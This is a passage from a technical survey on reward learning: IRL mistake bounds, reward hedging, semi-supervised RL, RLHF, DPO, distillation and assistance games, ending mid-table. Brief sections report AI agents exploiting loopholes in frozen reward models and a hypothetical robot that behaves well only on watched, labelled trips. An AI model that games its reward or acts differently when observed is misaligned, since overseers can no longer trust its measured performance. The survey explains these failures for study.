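Every cut goes through the centre of the ellipsoid, so by a standard result the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one. This bound is 85% for d = 2 and 96% for d = 10. The new ellipsoid has more than half the old volume because the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half also covers some of the discarded space.

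The volume can't shrink for ever, because candidates very close to θ always survive. If a cut removes θ′, then (θ′ − c) · (x* − x) < 0, and therefore (θ − θ′) · (x* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x* − x add up to at most 2, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. The surviving candidates always include a ball of radius ε/4, and the first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. After M mistakes, comparing the two volumes gives

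M / (2(d+1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε)

M ≤ 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε) = O(d² log(d/ε))

For ten features and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,570 mistakes, regardless of the number of tasks. Halving ε adds only about 150 mistakes, but doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the bound.

Amin and colleagues also prove that every learner makes Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes in the worst case. Their adversary tests one entry of θ at a time. The learner must choose between doing nothing, for a reward of 0, and an action worth θⱼ + Rⱼ. The adversary sets Rⱼ so that this sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, given what the learner knows. Each pass through the d entries causes at least d/4 mistakes on average and roughly halves the learner's remaining uncertainty, so about log(1/ε) passes are possible. For ten features and ε = 0.01, the proof gives an average of at least 12 mistakes, far below 1,570.

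The ellipsoid algorithm may not be the best choice in practice either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to problems where the reward depends on fixed facts about the case, such as a patient's age and weight. In the paper's tests, it needed more demonstrations than methods that adjust the reward estimate in small steps, although it had the better theoretical guarantee.

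Demonstrating a whole policy is a lot to expect of a teacher, so Amin and colleagues also analyse a teacher who watches single runs. A run can go badly by chance, so this teacher judges each action and objects when one is more than ε worse than the best available. The teacher then takes over from the state where that happened, because a fresh run might never reach it. A single run by the teacher is a noisy sample of the teacher's policy, so the learner averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. The bound rises to d²/ε² times logarithmic factors. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by more than 100. With full policies and ten features, the same change raises the bound only from about 1,060 to 1,570.

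### Few mistakes without knowing θ

The learner can do well without finding θ. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and keep doing well with most of θ still unknown. An unknown part of θ matters only when it affects the best policy for a new task. The learner then either does well enough anyway or makes a mistake, and the correction shrinks the ellipsoid.

Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. Once no possible task could lead to another mistake, the centre c lies within ε of θ in every entry. A learner with no control over the tasks can't bring this about, so the teacher has to keep checking. In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the task rewards. The learner can then find θ, and the teacher could stop supervising, if the available policies differ enough from one another in every direction.

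### What the guarantee depends on

The protocol assumes an optimal teacher, but both inequalities in the proof still hold if the demonstration is better than the learner's policy by more than ε. A teacher who steps in only when they can do that much better will therefore have to step in only a limited number of times. If a demonstration is worse than what the learner did, the cut may remove the true θ, and the algorithm has no way to restore it.

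The learner must also know how its actions change the world in each new task so that it can work out the best policy for c. Belogolovsky and colleagues estimate this from data and then treat the estimate as correct, as is common. If the estimate is wrong, the learner may do badly even with the right reward, and it will then change its beliefs about θ even though the error is in its model of the world.

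The teacher must also recognize a bad policy. Amin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the teacher only has to answer yes or no. They add that if a policy is suboptimal and the teacher doesn't notice, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable for matters of taste, such as which route is more pleasant, but much less convincing for damage that shows up late, such as when a car's driving wears out its brakes but looks fine on every trip until they fail.

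Finally, the bound counts every mistake that loses more than ε equally, whether it is a late coffee or a crash, and neither affects how the next task starts. A limit of 1,570 mistakes is useful for a robot that serves coffee, but not for one whose mistakes can't be undone.

### A teacher who does not point out mistakes

Some teachers keep giving demonstrations without judging the learner. For example, a navigation service recommends a route and then observes which one the driver takes. It has data on the travel time, traffic and number of turns for each route, but not on how much the driver cares about these. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues assume in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) that the driver always takes the route they like best. If the driver takes a different route from the recommended one, the service still can't determine how much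 worse its recommendation was, or whether the two were equally good.

Their algorithm also keeps a region of possible θ and cuts it, but it bases its recommendation on the centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged version of the region. Any cut through the centre of gravity removes a fixed share of the volume, whatever the dimension d. As *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains, the volume shrinks in this way in every round with a loss of at least 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. The losses in the other rounds add up to less than 1, and the total regret is O(d log T).

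The problem can be much harder if drivers take a route that is better than those the service recommends but not necessarily the best. Gollapudi and colleagues construct cases with two recommendations per round and exponentially many routes. In these cases, regret against the best route grows exponentially with d, up to a limit set by the number of rounds.

If teachers always show the best option, regret need not grow with T. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved that when θ and the options are vectors of length at most 1, a learner can achieve O(√d) regret over any number of rounds, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant in the proof is 2²¹, or about two million. The learner can lose at most 2 in a single round, so the bound is trivially true for the first million rounds.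 Nobody yet knows whether a fast algorithm can achieve this rate. The learner could also keep making smaller and smaller mistakes forever, even though the total regret is finite.

Other papers allow the teacher to be imperfect. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a certain structured class of options, a learner can achieve a regret of O((C+1) d log d) when C demonstrations are wrong, without knowing C beforehand. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) allows every demonstration to be somewhat suboptimal. The learner's regret compared with the teacher's choices then grows with the square root of the total reward the teacher gives up.

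### Many correct answers

A similar problem arises when developers train language models on answers written by experts. A maths question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, but the expert shows only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that answers a question, sees one correct answer and is never told whether its own was also correct. The learner starts with only a finite set of candidate rewards, one of which is the true reward that determines which answers are correct.

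Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, chooses a policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable, and it can fail here. Suppose that only "yes" is correct under one candidate reward, whatever the question, while both "yes" and "no" are correct under another. If the first is the true reward, every demonstration is "yes", which fits both candidates. Some policies whose answers are always correct under at least one candidate then maximize the likelihood by answering "yes" to the demonstrated questions, but answer "no" to every new one.

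Joshi and colleagues have the candidates vote. Each starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer that candidates with the largest total weight accept. In the example "yes" wins by 2 to 1. After each demonstration, the learner updates the weights:

- A candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to 0.
- A candidate that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's answer doubles.
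- A candidate that accepts both keeps its weight.

The total weight never increases, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one. The candidates that accept only the learner's answer therefore weigh at least as much as those that double, and their weight drops to 0. The true reward's weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake, even though the learner doesn't know it has made one. After M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the initial total of N for N candidates, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. By contrast, a simple majority vote among the candidates that fit the data so far can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

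If the demonstrations are sometimes wrong, the learner changes the weights more gently, by an amount that depends on a step size γ between 0 and 1. Over T rounds,

learner's loss ≤ (1 + 2γ) × teacher's loss + (log N)/γ

where both losses are relative to the best possible answers. Suppose the teacher loses 1,000 in total and log N is 20. With γ = 0.1, the learner loses at most 1,200 + 200 = 1,400, or 400 more than the teacher. With the best choice of γ, this excess is O(√(T log N)), so the average excess per question tends to 0.

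As with the ellipsoid algorithm, the learner does well without identifying the reward. Joshi and colleagues call this reward hedging because the learner protects itself against all the remaining candidates at once. The number of candidates is the main obstacle to using reward hedging on real models. A reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32 billion) possible settings, so the guarantee allows 32 billion mistakes, and a direct implementation must store a weight for every setting.

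*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extended the vote to rewards with continuous parameters. The learner covers the space of rewards with increasingly fine grids, and the points of all the grids vote together. Each point accepts any answer that is close enough to optimal, with a stricter threshold on finer grids. For d parameters, the number of rounds in which the learner loses more than ε is of order d log(1/ε). This is the same order as the lower bound of Amin and colleagues and better than the d² of the ellipsoid algorithm, although the teacher has to demonstrate in every round. The method is practical only in special cases, such as rewards that vary along a single curve, because the number of grid points generally grows exponentially with d.

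### The number of mistakes and the last mistake

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, applied the same voting rule to an abstract model of learning to write, in which a language is an infinite set of strings. The teacher reveals strings from an unknown language one by one, and in each round the learner must produce a valid string that the teacher hasn't yet shown. With N candidate languages, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes (rounded down), and for some sets of languages no learner can guarantee fewer. If M of the teacher's strings are wrong, a gentler version of the rule makes at most 2(M + log₂ N) mistakes.

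Earlier work on this model measured how long the learner takes to make its last mistake, which can be very different from the number of mistakes. Suppose two candidate languages share exactly a million strings, and the teacher begins with those. The learner can produce shared strings too, so it makes no mistakes until they run out. It must then guess between the languages, and the teacher can make the guess wrong. The learner makes one mistake in total, but only after a million rounds.

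When the set of languages is finite, the voting rule achieves both the bound on the number of mistakes and the earliest possible guarantee for when the last one occurs. With an infinite list of languages, the two goals conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues give a learner that makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes when the true language is number i on the list, or at most 30 for the thousandth language. They also construct a list on which any learner that matches the best earlier guarantees for when the last mistake occurs may have to make at least 999 mistakes on the thousandth language. A learner that makes few mistakes in total may therefore make some of them very late, so a long run without mistakes does not prove that the teacher can stop checking.

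## Human feedback on a fraction of the learner's episodes

In repeated tasks with corrections, the teacher has to check everything the learner does. Nobody can do that for a robot that makes thousands of trips or a language model that writes millions of answers. In 2016 Paul Christiano described semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a version of the problem in which the learner sees its reward in only a few episodes, called labelled episodes. The remaining, unlabelled episodes count just as much towards the learner's performance.

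If the owner rates one coffee trip in a hundred, the robot can still learn from the other 99. It learns from them how a full cup tips and which doors stick, and a reward model fitted to the rated trips can estimate the reward for the unrated ones.

### Learning from unlabelled episodes

Finn, Yu and colleagues introduced the first practical algorithm for this problem in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their version, the reward is available to the learner only in some settings. For example, a car's reward may be available on a closed course full of instruments, but not on the public roads where the car then has to keep learning.

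One approach is to fit a reward model to the labels and use it on the road. But this model has seen only closed courses, so it may be wrong about roads. Finn and colleagues use a form of IRL in which the learner is its own teacher:

1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning where the reward is visible.
2. Record runs of this policy and treat them as demonstrations.
3. Run a second policy in the unlabelled settings, and adjust a reward model so that it scores the recorded runs above the new ones.
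4. Train the second policy on that reward model, and return to step 3.

Step 3 assumes, as in maximum entropy IRL, that the probability of a run grows exponentially with its total reward. No step after step 1 uses the labels. The table gives success rates for three simulated robots over a wide range of settings.

| Task | Trained only where reward was visible | Reward model fitted to labels | IRL on the learner's own runs | True reward everywhere |
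|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get round an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a target with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump over a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In the first two tasks, training on the fitted reward model gave worse results than no further training, while IRL gave better results than even training on the true reward. Finn and colleagues attribute IRL's advantage over the true reward to shaping, in which the inferred reward guides the learner more on the way to the goal. In a fourth task, where the arm had to find its target in a camera image, IRL raised the success rate from 69% to 92%.

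The formal definition assumes that labelled and unlabelled settings come from the same distribution, but in the experiments the unlabelled settings were harder. The wall was 0.2 metres high where the reward was visible and 0.5 metres high where it was not. The results therefore show that a skill can carry over from easy cases to difficult ones, but not what happens when a learner can tell which episodes are labelled and could gain from treating them differently.

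### Why the labels should fall at random

Suppose each trip earns a reward R between 0 and 1, and the owner labels a share p of the trips. Let L be 1 for a labelled trip and 0 for any other. Then

average over labelled trips = true average + Cov(L, R) / p

where the covariance Cov(L, R) measures how far labels and good behaviour go together. Say the owner labels 1% of trips and always switches on the kitchen light to watch. A robot that carries the coffee perfectly when the light is on and spills it otherwise has a measured average of 1.0. Its true average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. The covariance is only 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0099, but dividing it by p turns it into an error of 0.99. The rarer the labels, the larger this error can be.

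A policy like this can arise without any intention to deceive. If training uses only the labelled trips, it doesn't penalize spilling coffee in the dark, so the habit can persist. Choosing at random after each trip whether to label it, as in the Arbital scheme, makes the covariance zero for every policy. The robot that spills 99% of its cups then scores about 0.01 on the labelled trips too.

Sampling error remains. If each trip is either good or bad and n randomly chosen trips are labeled, the standard error of the measured share of good trips is √(v(1 − v)/n), where v is the true share. For v = 0.9 and 100 labels it is 0.03, so the measured share will usually fall between 0.84 and 0.96. The error is almost the same whether the 100 labels come from 10,000 trips or a million, but halving it takes 400 labels.

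Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A robot that spills a cup on 3% of its trips has a 5% chance of passing 100 random checks in a row, and it would spill about 300 cups over 10,000 trips.

The error grows when a designer uses the same labels to choose a policy and to measure it. Suppose the designer scores 100 policies on 100 labelled trips each, and every policy has a true average of 0.5. The best will score about 0.63 by luck. To measure the chosen policy fairly, the designer needs new labels, drawn after the choice.

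Labeling randomly chosen episodes is the right way to measure a policy, but it can waste labels during training, since most may go to episodes whose outcome the reward model could already predict. Much of the work on human feedback is about choosing which episodes to show people so that the learner improves fastest.

### Comparing clips of the learner's behaviour

The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues became the model for later work on RLHF. Three processes run side by side:

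1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the latest behaviour. A person marks one as better, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model is refitted to all the comparisons so far.

The reward model predicts which of two clips a person will choose by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the total predicted reward in each clip. If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If the person chooses the second, the penalty is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.3, compared with 0.3 for the expected answer, and training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently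 than they scored them.

The raters were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the method close to the performance of an ordinary learner trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward, the method did slightly better than that learner, perhaps again because of shaping.

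Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In the racing game *Enduro*, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the learner beat a standard algorithm that trained on the real score. In *Q\*bert*, the learner never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

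The method could also teach behaviors for which no score exists. In less than an hour, one of the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to write a reward function for a backflip, and a person can't demonstrate the movement with a one-legged body, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

### Old questions and new behaviour

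Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the human feedback at the start of training. In *Pong*, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Clips from early training show many lost points and few won ones, so a reward model fitted only to them may estimate the reward for winning points poorly. DAgger addresses the same problem in imitation learning by collecting labels in the states the learner currently reaches.

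In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not help significantly in any of nine games, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen models. When feedback continued during training, raters saw such behaviour as soon as it became common and marked it down, which closed the loopholes.

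Continued feedback still requires a way to choose which recent clips to show. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible reason. Many later methods store all past behaviour and search it for the most informative pair of clips. Reward models tend to disagree about strange situations, often ones the learner no longer visits. In a test where the learner had to cross a square to reach a goal, most of the clips chosen this way came from places the current policy no longer visited. The answers improved the reward model as a whole but did little to improve the policy.

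Hu and colleagues asked about clips picked at random from roughly the ten most recent episodes, and drew half of the policy's training data from the same episodes. With the same number of comparisons, this beat two leading methods on all six simulated walking and running tasks, and it did well on three tasks with a robot arm. Asking 20% or 50% of the questions about older behaviour made the results worse. A program answered every question from the true reward, without mistakes, so the tests don't cover tired or careless raters, or people who prefer a clip because it misleads them.

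### A reward that only its own learner can use

Asking about current behaviour has a drawback that appears when someone reuses the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), the original learner trained alongside its reward model in the usual way. A new learner then trained from random behaviour on the finished model.

For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original learner practised between rounds of questions. Its total practice ranged from one million to eight million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. With more practice, the original learner improved but the fresh learners did worse. The researchers suggest that a well-practised learner produces almost only good clips, so the reward model learns to distinguish good running from very good running. It would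 then get few examples of the progress from stumbling to running, where a fresh learner needs guidance.

They found a related failure in a small world with two rooms, where the learner is rewarded for staying in the inner one. The original learner rarely left that room, so nothing constrained the reward model's predictions for the outer room, and some were far too high. Fresh learners sometimes went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failure, because their errors in unfamiliar places partly cancel. More practice did not make fresh learners noticeably worse in such small worlds, so the HalfCheetah result may not hold everywhere.

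These findings are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues because the two papers test different products. Someone who only wants a good policy for this task should ask about the policy's current behaviour. A reward that will be used to train other learners, or in another environment, also requires comparisons of clumsy and unusual behaviour.

In theory, a learner can explore first and ask for feedback later. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the learner first explores without any reward, seeking out whatever is unfamiliar. It then chooses actions from its records to ask about, and a person labels each one good or bad. Each time, it asks about the action on which any two models of the person's answers differ most, considering only models that agree closely on the earlier questions. The learner then plans from its records,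 without acting again.

The learner asks on the order of H × D² questions, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode and D measures how complicated the person's judgements can be. For judgements based on d features, D is at most proportional to d. The number of questions doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment or the accuracy demanded of the final policy. This is because every action is worth either 0 or 1, and the person's probability of being right exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Once the learner knows which answer the person is more likely to give, it knows that reward exactly. The margin is 0.3 for an expert who is right at least 80% of the time, but the problem would be very hard with a person who is close to guessing.

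Under the theorem, the learner can ask all its questions before it has a policy because its exploration has already covered everywhere a good policy might go. A robot in a small flat could perhaps explore that thoroughly. A language model can't explore every possible answer to every prompt, so the choice between old and new feedback matters a great deal for language models.

### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

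For a language model, an episode is usually one question and one answer, and the teacher compares two answers to the same question. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates offline RLHF, which uses a preference dataset collected in advance, from online RLHF, which collects more comparisons as training proceeds. Researchers call answers on-policy if the model being trained wrote them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) identifies coverage as the limit of the offline approach, because a dataset can't be used to correct answers that don't appear in it.

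In both versions, training usually maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the predicted reward for answer y to question x, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref. A large λ keeps the policy close to π_ref, which also keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

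The largest reported gain from fresh feedback comes from a Google DeepMind team. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 questions. They compared four ways to collect the comparisons:

- The offline method collects all of them on answers from the original model.
- The periodic method collects new answers from an updated model after every 25,600 questions, and retrains from the start each time.
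- The online method updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 questions.
- The fourth method is also online, but chooses which answers to compare. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and 100 small reward networks predict the preference for every pair. The rater sees the pair on which these predictions vary most.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method. The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. One question was whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." were the least informative pair, since a choice between them reveals almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

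Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The usual training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it wins the comparison, minus one half, so any gain for one answer is an equal loss for the other. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to every signal, and training no longer collapsed.

The tenfold saving comes from both fresh answers and well-chosen pairs, so it overstates the benefit of fresh answers alone. The rater was a larger model trained on human preferences, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, while real people's choices are less regular. The projected thousandfold saving at a million comparisons comes from extending two fitted curves well beyond the data.

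Asking for feedback where reward models disagree worked well here, although it had failed in Atari games. Unlike the methods that Hu and colleagues criticized, this one takes all 16 answers from the current policy, so even the most uncertain pair is relevant to it. That difference can't fully explain the better result, since Christiano and colleagues also chose from recent behaviour and had mixed results.

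### When the model's own answers are too weak

Other recent tests use direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above satisfies

r(x, y) = λ log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same question. DPO can therefore put the log ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices. Suppose λ = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, which predicts that people prefer A 53% of the time. For the prediction to reach 73%, training would have to increase the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of about 22,000.

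DPO can learn from a fixed dataset or from new answers, so researchers can change the data while keeping the algorithm the same. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared data sources this way using a version of Meta's Llama model. Training on the model's own answers gave a higher win rate than training on answers from a pool of other models in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), but a lower one in creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). An equal mixture of the two sources did best overall. With a second, weaker starting model, training on the mixture won 20.6% of comparisons against a strong reference model, compared with 15.2% for the model's own answers and 14.2% for the other models' answers. The model generated all of its own answers before this training, so the experiment shows the value of judging a model's own answers, but not of repeating this as the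 model changes.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, collected new answers for a second round. In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from a fixed dataset. But Zephyr, which started with a much lower score, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed ones. After that round on fixed data, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own new answers and only 3.0 from more fixed data. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, gained almost nothing from fixed data in the first round and lost 1.6 points with its own answers.

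Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers first and good ones later. A weak model's own answers may all be poor in similar ways, so comparing two of them reveals little about what makes an answer good. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a learner without demonstrations made no progress no matter how many comparisons it received.

So fresh feedback usually works better than a fixed dataset once the model's own attempts are good enough to be worth judging, and the advantage is clearest on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. Before that point, good answers from other sources help more. Another model supplied the preferences in all three experiments, which made the comparisons cheap and consistent. Human raters disagree with one another and vary in skill, so it is uncertain how large the differences would be with them.

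### A teacher model that scores every word

On-policy distillation also trains a model on its own answers, but a stronger language model takes the place of the rater. The learner writes an answer. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the teacher model computes the probability that it would have written the same token at that point. The learner's training signal for that token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_learner(token)

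If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5, the signal is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.5 when the teacher gives it 0.8. Averaged over the learner's answers, the total signal is minus the KL divergence between learner and teacher, so it reaches its maximum of zero only when the two policies are the same.

This is close to DAgger, since the teacher labels situations the learner reached by its own actions. The feedback is also much denser than in RLHF. A person comparing two 500-token answers provides at most one bit of information, while the teacher model scores each token separately, which shows where an answer went wrong.

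Distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, and whose probabilities the learner's developers can compute. The learner is trained to copy the teacher's behaviour, including any tendency to flatter or make things up. RLHF only needs someone who can recognize the better of two attempts, so the learner can end up better than any available example. Ibarz and colleagues' agents, for instance, reached superhuman scores in *Pong* and *Enduro*, which they could not have done by perfectly imitating the human players. Distillation is therefore well suited to passing a large model's skills to a smaller one, but the large model still needs human feedback or some other source of reward to learn what people want.

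### How RLHF relates to inverse reinforcement learning

Both RLHF and IRL fit a reward to human choices, and the most common versions of both assume a Boltzmann teacher. In maximum entropy IRL, when actions have predictable outcomes, a demonstration is a choice among all possible runs of the task, so the sum in the Boltzmann formula covers every run. In RLHF, the person chooses between two clips, so the sum has only two terms.

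Suppose four routes to the table have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The owner demonstrates the best route with probability 64%, and prefers it to the second-best in a direct comparison with probability 73%. The demonstration is evidence that the route is better than all three alternatives, while the comparison concerns only one of them.

A demonstration can be treated as a choice of one run over every other possible run, which makes it more informative than a comparison of two runs but also harder to use. Learning from it requires a sum over all possible runs. With millions of them, nobody can compute that sum, so Finn and colleagues estimate it from a sample of runs by the current policy. A comparison needs no such estimate, and the learner doesn't have to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, because it has just shown them both runs.

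IRL also differs from RLHF in that it infers the reward from the teacher's behaviour, whereas in RLHF the learner acts, perhaps very badly, and the teacher only judges. Fitting a reward model to comparisons is therefore not strictly IRL, although both are cases of the reward-rational choice that Jeon and colleagues describe. DPO is closer to IRL in one respect, because its formula recovers the reward for which a given policy is optimal. But that policy is the learner's own, and training changes it until the implied reward fits people's preferences.

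Both kinds of evidence can also train the same reward model. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the learner's early play with random clips from human demonstrations, and automatically marked the human clip as better. This turns each demonstration into a series of comparisons and requires no extra human time. It raised scores in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where a learner rarely finds reward by chance. It lowered scores in *Breakout* because the human players had never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it.

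## Assistance games, in which human and machine act together

In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and share a reward that only the human knows. In the methods described so far, by contrast, the teacher only demonstrates, corrects or judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced their version of the game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and researchers still use both names.

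The game was a response to a simpler plan, which the essay *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* recalls as running IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximize whatever reward came out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it. First, a robot that watches its owner drink coffee every morning may infer that drinking coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself instead of for its owner. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximizing the owner's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left too long on the heat.

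### One reward for two players

The game adds a second player to the MDP:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
2. At each step, both players see the current state s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot.
3. Both score R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each sees what the other did.
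4. The world moves to a new state that depends on both actions, and the players return to step 2.

The robot's policy can use only the states and actions it has seen, so it can't simply read θ off its score.

Teaching and learning increase the shared reward, even though the reward has no term for either, because a robot that knows more about θ earns more later. An owner may therefore take a minute to show the robot the rug, and the robot may take a minute to ask about it. Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, but an employee also has their own aims, whereas the robot in an assistance game has none and can go wrong only because of what it doesn't know.

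Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already studied helpers who don't know a person's goal. Their model treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not describe someone who changes their behaviour to teach the helper.

### From two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies is easier in CIRL than in cooperative games generally, because θ is the only private information and it never changes. When both players have private information, each must reason about everything the other might have seen, and general algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time.

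A hypothetical coordinator sees everything except θ. Before each step, it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ, such as "go left if you care about the rug, and right if you don't". The human follows the rule, and the coordinator uses the human's action to update the probabilities of θ. A rule that sent the human left in both cases would reveal nothing about θ. The coordinator can therefore weigh the immediate reward from each rule against the later benefit of what it reveals.

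This coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states, where |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. It follows that in some optimal pair, the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ. If it is 88% sure that the owner minds about the rug, it can act the same way whether it learned this from two trips or twenty.

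With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth in the number of θ values. Because the human knows θ and everything the robot knows, their method can find the human's best action for each θ separately. Even so, planning over beliefs is usually too slow to do while the robot works, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

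The coordinator also has to program both players, but nobody can program a person. If several pairs of policies are equally good, the two players may settle on different ones. For example, an owner could tap the left side of the tray to mean either "go round the rug" or "go over it", and either convention works as long as the robot uses the same one.

### Why a good teacher does not act as if alone

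Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide the game into two phases to compare it with apprenticeship learning. Human and robot take turns in the learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in the deployment phase. The robot learns nothing more about θ during deployment, so its best policy maximizes the reward averaged over its belief about θ. When the reward is linear in θ, this means acting as though θ equalled its average under that belief.

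Suppose the human spends the learning phase earning as much immediate reward as possible, as if the robot weren't there. The robot's best response is then IRL, which means working out which values of θ would make that behaviour optimal and maximizing the average reward over them. But the human may be able to do better by behaving differently.

In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

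A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below, and has no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that sees two paperclips therefore concludes that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It expects 67.5 from 90 paperclips and 50 from the mixture, so it makes 90 paperclips. When it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. If θ is 0.55, the human has these options:

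| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.1 | 90 paperclips | 49.5 | 50.6 |
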